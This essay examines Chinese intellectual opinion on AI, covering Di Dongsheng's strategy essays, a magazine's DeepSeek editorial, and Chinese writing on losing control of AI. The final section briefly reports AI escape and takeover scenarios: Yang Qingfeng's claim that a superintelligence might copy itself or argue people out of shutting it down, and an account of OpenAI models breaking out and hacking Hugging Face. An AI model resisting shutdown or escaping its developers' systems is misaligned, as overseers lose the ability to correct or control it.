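In the September essay, *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to the Daoist search for immortality, and Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who improves ports, mines and hospitals one at a time. He expects American chip sanctions to fail because they have pushed China to build its own supply chain, which he thinks could go on the "counterattack" within five years. He attributes Chinese strength in algorithms to an inborn ethnic talent for mathematics, citing photographs of Olympiad winners and AI research teams, which do not show that any such talent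 is inborn.

Di argues that data and cash flow may ultimately decide the contest, and that most of both will come from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States. He urges the government to use subsidies, finance and "diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, including driverless cars, medical systems and even military systems. He says China should capture the market quickly, selling at a loss if necessary. He also argues that free, open models would win over foreign developers, and links this approach to Mao's strategy of encirclement.

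Di's plan relies on free models to lead users on to Chinese cloud services, cars and robots that collect data and earn money, but people can use the models without any of these. A hospital in Nairobi that installs an open-weight model on its own server pays DeepSeek nothing and sends no patient data to China, which the DeepSeek editorial presents as an advantage of local installation. Governments that understand what the free models are meant to lead to may also hesitate. Two other Chinese scholars, cited in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a commentary by the American think tank CSIS, recommend a gentler course in which China sets up regional organisations, shares training data and technology, and helps its partners build infrastructure. That would probably meet less resistance, though it would also give China less control.

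Di also assumes that the most powerful models will not bring a decisive advantage. He suspects that AI will keep getting closer to superintelligence without reaching it, and he predicts that the American investment bubble will burst by 2030. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst who introduced the translation, replies that China may have an AI bubble of its own. The fast progress of AI since Di wrote also makes his assumption look riskier. If the best systems turn out to matter far more than good ones, a large market for cheap models will not make up for lacking the best.

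### Values and acceleration

In the April speech, Di is unusually frank about the politics of AI models. He says that language models shape users' values, image models shape their sense of beauty, and video models shape the stories they believe. He concludes that China and the United States are competing for "dominance over global political ideology" and that the Party should treat control of AI as a matter of survival.

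His main example is less alarming. Chinese companies take popular short romances, move the plot from Shenzhen to Los Angeles or Paris, and replace the fox spirits of Chinese legend with vampires. Di thinks whoever controls the structure of such stories can put an audience under a kind of hypnosis. James Farquharson, who translated the speech, doubts that they convey distinctly Chinese values. His doubt seems reasonable, since the adaptations remove the Chinese setting and folklore. Open models have a similar weakness as instruments of ideology, because developers abroad can retrain them to give different answers.

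Di openly agrees with OpenAI's central point that exported models carry their makers' politics, and he sees this as an advantage for China. His position is awkward for the magazine's editors, who dismiss OpenAI's warnings about "authoritarian AI" as lobbying.

Di and the editors both oppose Peter Thiel and the technological right, but they object to different things. In the passage that ChinAI quotes, the editors condemn Silicon Valley's "accelerationist" path for its "little regard for the broader welfare of humanity". Di also wants acceleration, but of a kind he calls "centre-left", in which the state would let capital develop technology quickly and rebuke it when it became too greedy. In his speech, he says little about the editors' worries over work and social ties.

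### Jobs and the political order

In the September essay, Di is gloomier about jobs than the editors. He writes that cars put coachmen out of work but created far more jobs for drivers, as well as work for mechanics and road builders. He thinks AI will destroy jobs without replacing them, because robots will make and repair the robots. He expects employment to become a privilege and society to divide into people who control AI and people whom it controls. Di would judge whether a country is truly socialist by the distance between the two groups.

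Marx expected abundance to let society distribute goods according to need, but Di predicts "distribution according to disruption", in which the government gives the most to the people it fears most. This is a serious objection to the editorial's hope that collective action under socialism will protect everyday life, because a state can own or direct much of the economy and still give the gains to whoever makes the most trouble.

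Di's forecast about jobs is less certain than he makes it sound, since a coachman in 1900 could not have listed the jobs that cars would create either. Chinese officials and economists have also begun to work on the problem. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that Hunan province's AI plan of October 2025 emphasises assessing the risk to employment. Labour arbitrators in Beijing have held that replacing a role with AI does not count as a "material change in objective circumstances" that would weaken a worker's contract. This helps people who already have jobs but does little for the new graduates whom Di expects to find no work. In June 2026 the labour economist Cai Fang called for living wages, pensions that do not depend on contributions, and broader income support, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*.

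Di hopes AI will strengthen the state even as it unsettles society. In the April speech he proposes registering every purchase under a real name, so that software can pick out officials who are probably corrupt. He also wants civil servants to use AI models that directly explain the top leaders' documents, which he thinks could end the ancient struggle between rulers, ministers and the bureaucracy. But local officials often understand their orders and have their own reasons for not carrying them out. A clearer chain of command also would not help bad news reach the leaders. By September Di was less sure that control from above was the answer. He wrote that the most flexible institutions would do best in the age of AI, but left open whether that favoured free expression, regulation or some balance of the two.

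## What the essays can show about Chinese elite opinion on AI

Jeffrey Ding recommended the DeepSeek editorial as a way to understand how Chinese liberal intellectuals see AI. The "Chinese elite" can mean the officials who make AI policy, the scientists and company leaders who build the systems, or the public intellectuals who interpret AI for other educated people. Beijing Cultural Review is good evidence of what some of the intellectuals think, but at best indirect evidence of what the other two groups think.

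### Officials, builders and intellectuals

Officials have their own reasons for changing course. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, China's AI policy has swung between control and growth since the top leaders began paying close attention to AI in 2017. The swings depend on how advanced the leaders think Chinese technology is and on how the economy is doing. DeepSeek restored their confidence in the technology while the economy stayed weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. Carnegie expects this to make Beijing's next moves harder than ever to anticipate, even for people inside China, presumably including magazine editors in Beijing.

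Company leaders have good reason not to set out their politics in a magazine. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School explains that Chinese people distinguish officials, who are "within the system", from entrepreneurs, who are outside it and need officials for licences, credit and clear rules. In 2020 the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma then largely disappeared from public view for five years.

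The groups do overlap, but only in exceptional cases. Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. Wang Huning, a former professor, rose much higher, and a Hoover Institution podcast describes him as the Party's lead ideologist.

The magazine's best-known contributors are public intellectuals, including the economist Yao Yang, the legal scholar Jiang Shigong and the political scientist Cheng Yawen. None of the three builds AI. David Ownby doubts that any Chinese intellectual journal has a very large audience, and he thinks hardly any young people read such journals. If he is right, DeepSeek's young engineers are unlikely to read the magazine. Officials may read it, but there is little evidence of how many do.

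### From printing an essay to believing it

An opinion printed in the magazine reflects what the elite believes only if the author wrote freely, the editors and translators chose a fair sample, and officials and engineers share the opinion or at least pay attention to it. All three assumptions are doubtful.

Censorship limits what authors can write, but officials do not necessarily approve of everything that is published. A friend of Ownby's published a mild article about the silence of the Shanghai lockdown. The friend's minder found nothing wrong with it, but it still had to come down because 20 million people had read it. A magazine with a small print run probably has more freedom, so its essays need not reflect what officials think.

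Censorship also skews the journal's discussion of AI. Bequelin thinks the real political danger is that AI lets states watch their citizens constantly, and his worst example is Xinjiang, which Chinese editors cannot discuss. The journal's editors can blame capital for the harm AI does, but they could hardly blame the Party. Their editorial is therefore good evidence that they distrust tech capital, but not that they are relaxed about how the state uses AI.

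Ownby gives the best account of how editors shape what they print in a Center for Advanced China Research interview, *David Ownby on the Lack of Dialogue among China's Intellectuals* (2023). In May 2023 he spent an afternoon with the editors of a journal from which he had translated about thirty essays. He had found the essays timely and mildly critical of the government, so he was surprised that the editors were "completely team China and anti-America". They gave him five issues on how the Chinese see America. Most of the essays seemed good on their own, and many cited only English-language sources. But when he read them together, with an introduction explaining how to interpret them, they conveyed a different message. He decided that he had paid too little attention to how the editors packaged the essays.

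Ownby does not name the journal, but he compares it to *The Atlantic*, as Yang Ping does his own magazine, so Beijing Cultural Review is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess. If it is right, it helps to explain Ding's "liberal" label. Ownby thinks most of the journal's readers are probably liberals of some sort, and his liberal friends told him that they had all published there. That would also make the magazine more open to liberals than its translated essays suggest. The journal's editors were less triumphant in print than in person, and Ownby thinks they cared about being convincing, so an editorial may be milder than its editors' views.

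Translators make their own selection. Ownby chose essays that seemed mildly critical, which made the journal look more critical than its editors were. Reading the China Dream's *Thinking China in the Age of Trump and Xi*, a collection of translations, notes that the great majority of Chinese public intellectuals in prominent venues are men, and adds commentaries by two women, Guo Yuhua and Cai Xia, to correct for this. Subscribers voted for the DeepSeek editorial, a fierce attack on Silicon Valley, and probably would not have chosen a careful essay on data standards.

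Even a fair sample of essays would not amount to a national debate. Ownby had imagined the texts he translated as parts of a continuing dialogue, but on his 2023 trip almost nobody mentioned a colleague's recent work. In Shanghai he asked a New Confucian scholar about a rival in Beijing who publishes on the same topic. The scholar had not read him and was not embarrassed about it. Ownby blames fatigue after years of pressure from Xi Jinping to conform and three years of pandemic controls. People read what their friends post on WeChat, and many professors spend their spare time giving paid talks to businesspeople. He admits that the trip was short and unsystematic, and DeepSeek may have revived discussion since. But if he is broadly right, several essays with the same argument may only show that several people reacted separately to the same news.

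An essay can be evidence that other intellectuals disagree with it. In *How China's New Left Embraced the State*, Ownby (2024) infers from Jiang Shigong's essay supporting Xi Jinping Thought that Jiang believed other intellectuals did not take Xi's ideas seriously. The DeepSeek editorial might be similar. It urges readers not to be pessimistic about AI, which its writers would have less reason to do if everyone around them were optimistic.

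The evidence that essays shape policy is thin. Ownby's clearest case of scholars influencing policy is Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people, where the Party secretary Bo Xilai spent heavily on affordable housing and public works and gave rural people credits for their land to help them move to the city. New Left scholars supported him enthusiastically, and one of them, Cui Zhiyuan, took leave from Tsinghua University to help. The scholars had influence because an ambitious politician wanted their ideas, but their influence did not protect the project when Bo lost power in 2012 and was later sentenced to life in prison.

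Bequelin writes that the Party lets intellectuals shape policy through internal state channels. The most important advice may therefore be in papers the public never sees. Di Dongsheng, who often meets officials, could be telling them what he publishes, or something blunter. Outsiders cannot tell whether a published essay repeats private advice or is a bid for attention by someone officials have not consulted.

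### The same arguments elsewhere

Comparing the magazine with other Chinese writing is a better way to judge how common its opinions are. Its hopes for open models are not unusual. Xi Heng and Wang Han (2025), *以开源通用模型奠定数字社会主义的技术基石*, an article by two scholars of public administration in the Chinese newspaper *Financial News* on 7 April 2025, calls open general models the technical foundation of "digital socialism". Xi and Wang reason in more explicitly Marxist terms than the magazine's editors. They argue that private ownership suits data badly because many people can use the same data at once, and that open models let developers around the world produce together, as in Marx's "association of free individuals". They also cite a Chinese public computing network that, by their figures, serves 170,000 developers.

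They are more specific than the editors about what socialism would add. They propose trials of a digital basic income, funded from the market value of data, and public ownership to prevent a monopoly on artificial general intelligence. They even see something worth reviving in Cybersyn, Chile's failed attempt in the 1970s to steer an economy by computer. But they jump quickly from free software to "distribution according to need", and their argument has the same problem as the editors', since free models still run on privately owned servers.

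The state press shares the editors' enthusiasm for open models but not their worry about capital. In July 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) credited Chinese companies with responding to export controls through independent innovation and open models. One of its examples is a model from Meituan, a huge delivery platform that would count as tech capital. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) objects to Western analysts who treat DeepSeek as a Cold War shock. The magazine's editors would agree with both articles about American hostility. Their distrust of large technology companies is more distinctive, and it is the editorial's weakest evidence of official opinion.

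In *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* (*Greater Bay Area Review*, 2025), Huang Ping calls the AI contest a trial of national strength, while some other Chinese writers dismiss the race as an American story.

Zhu Songchun also thinks an American story serves American companies, but a different one. As Yuan (2025) reports in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu argued that the United States presents data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country can overcome. In his view, this draws investment to America and makes companies elsewhere lose confidence and innovate less. Zhu calls this a struggle to control the narrative and wants China to stop copying the Western approach. His alternative, "small data, big tasks", would have AI learn from few examples and draw on models of human thought. He also wants general AI to find its own tasks and make decisions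 based on values.

Eight days after the interview, DeepSeek released R1. The model supported Zhu's point that clever algorithms can make up for some missing chips, but it was a large language model, the approach he wanted China to rely on less. The editors celebrate DeepSeek as a new path, but by Zhu's standards it is at most a cheaper version of the old one. His preferred path is still unproven. Zhu also runs an institute and promotes his own test for general AI, so he stands to gain if others accept his account. Still, a scientist and a group of editors both came to suspect American motives, though they disagree about what China should build.

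### Ownership or loss of control

The editors see ownership and social disruption as the dangers of AI. In the passages that ChinAI quotes, "runaway" describes tech capital. Neither those passages nor Marianne Lu's summary mentions the possibility that an advanced AI system could itself escape human control.

This view of where the danger lies predates DeepSeek. Liu Haijun, a professor of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, argues in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (2021) that AI could give people more free time and wealth, but that under private ownership it makes them unemployed, widens inequality and leaves them enslaved by things. He thinks only public ownership can resolve this paradox. The philosopher Yuan Wei similarly concludes in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* that whether AI serves or endangers society depends on the mode of production. The editors could have taken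 this argument from Chinese Marxism and added DeepSeek to it.

Official thinking may point the same way. Bequelin writes that Chinese politics treats AI as an instrument whose effects the Party ultimately owns, not as an uncontrollable force. The word "safety" can also mislead. The China Media Project says that companies must file their models with the internet regulator before launch, and that the regulator's standards differ greatly from what American developers mean by AI safety.

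Chinese writers do discuss loss of control. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that readers should take superintelligence seriously rather than treat it as science fiction. He thinks AI will not just keep improving as a tool but will at some point become an agent, with knowledge that does not come from human experience. It might solve problems that people cannot, but it might also end human life and "reset" civilisation. If people tried to switch it off, it might freeze, copy itself or talk them out of it.

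Yang's essay appeared in 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*), a leading state journal, so censorship alone would not explain why another magazine left the subject out. Yang writes that only a handful of scholars share his view of superintelligence as a political problem, and that most people regard it as a product of the media's imagination.

His remedies are less convincing than his warning. He hopes for a kind of contract between people and machines, which he had already proposed in Yang and Zhou (2024), *Superintelligence*, and imagines a system that values humanity so highly that it would shut itself down on request. In the end he suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. An engineer would want a way to check that the system deserved that trust. In Yang (2025), *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*,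 he is closer to the technical debate and finds a solid logical basis for "superalignment", the effort to keep AI more capable than people under human control.

Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan, brings the two kinds of danger together in *AI 时代的数智治理* (2026), published in the journal *Science & Technology Review*. The paper's central conflict is between superalignment and "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants to develop AI at full speed and accepts that it may push humanity aside. Chen's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back after Microsoft and 95% of the staff supported him. To Chen, this showed how hard it is for idealists to survive when computing power brings political power.

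Much of Chen's essay is consistent with the DeepSeek editorial. Chen borrows the idea of "techno-feudalism" from the economists Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand, who compare platforms to lords collecting rent. The essay also warns that AI will destroy jobs faster than people can retrain, and gives the example of Chinese online retailers that replaced many of their customer service workers with AI from 2024. But Chen also fears that AI could become conscious and turn against people, and calls for a global commission to regulate it. Some of the evidence for this fear is weak. Chen quotes AI agents complaining about their "masters" on a social network built for them, but programs trained on human conversation can produce such complaints without being conscious.

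Chen's account of OpenAI shows how close the editors come to the same worry about controlling AI. They accuse American companies of hurrying AI into use, and a company that does this would probably also neglect the work of controlling its systems. The editors' faith in socialism is harder to extend to this problem, because public ownership does not by itself keep a powerful system under control. Open models would also make control harder, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

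The subject has also become more prominent since the editorial. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models. According to Cowhig (2026), *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, the state-run *Global Times* reported in September a warning from three researchers at Anthropic that AI could destroy humanity within the decade if it got out of control. Relaying American fears about American technology is safer for the newspaper than raising the same fears about a Chinese company, but its readers still got the warning.

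Beijing Cultural Review may have published something similar among its many untranslated essays. The 2025 editorial shows what the magazine's editors considered the main danger that spring, but it doesn't establish that they or its other authors never worried about losing control of AI.
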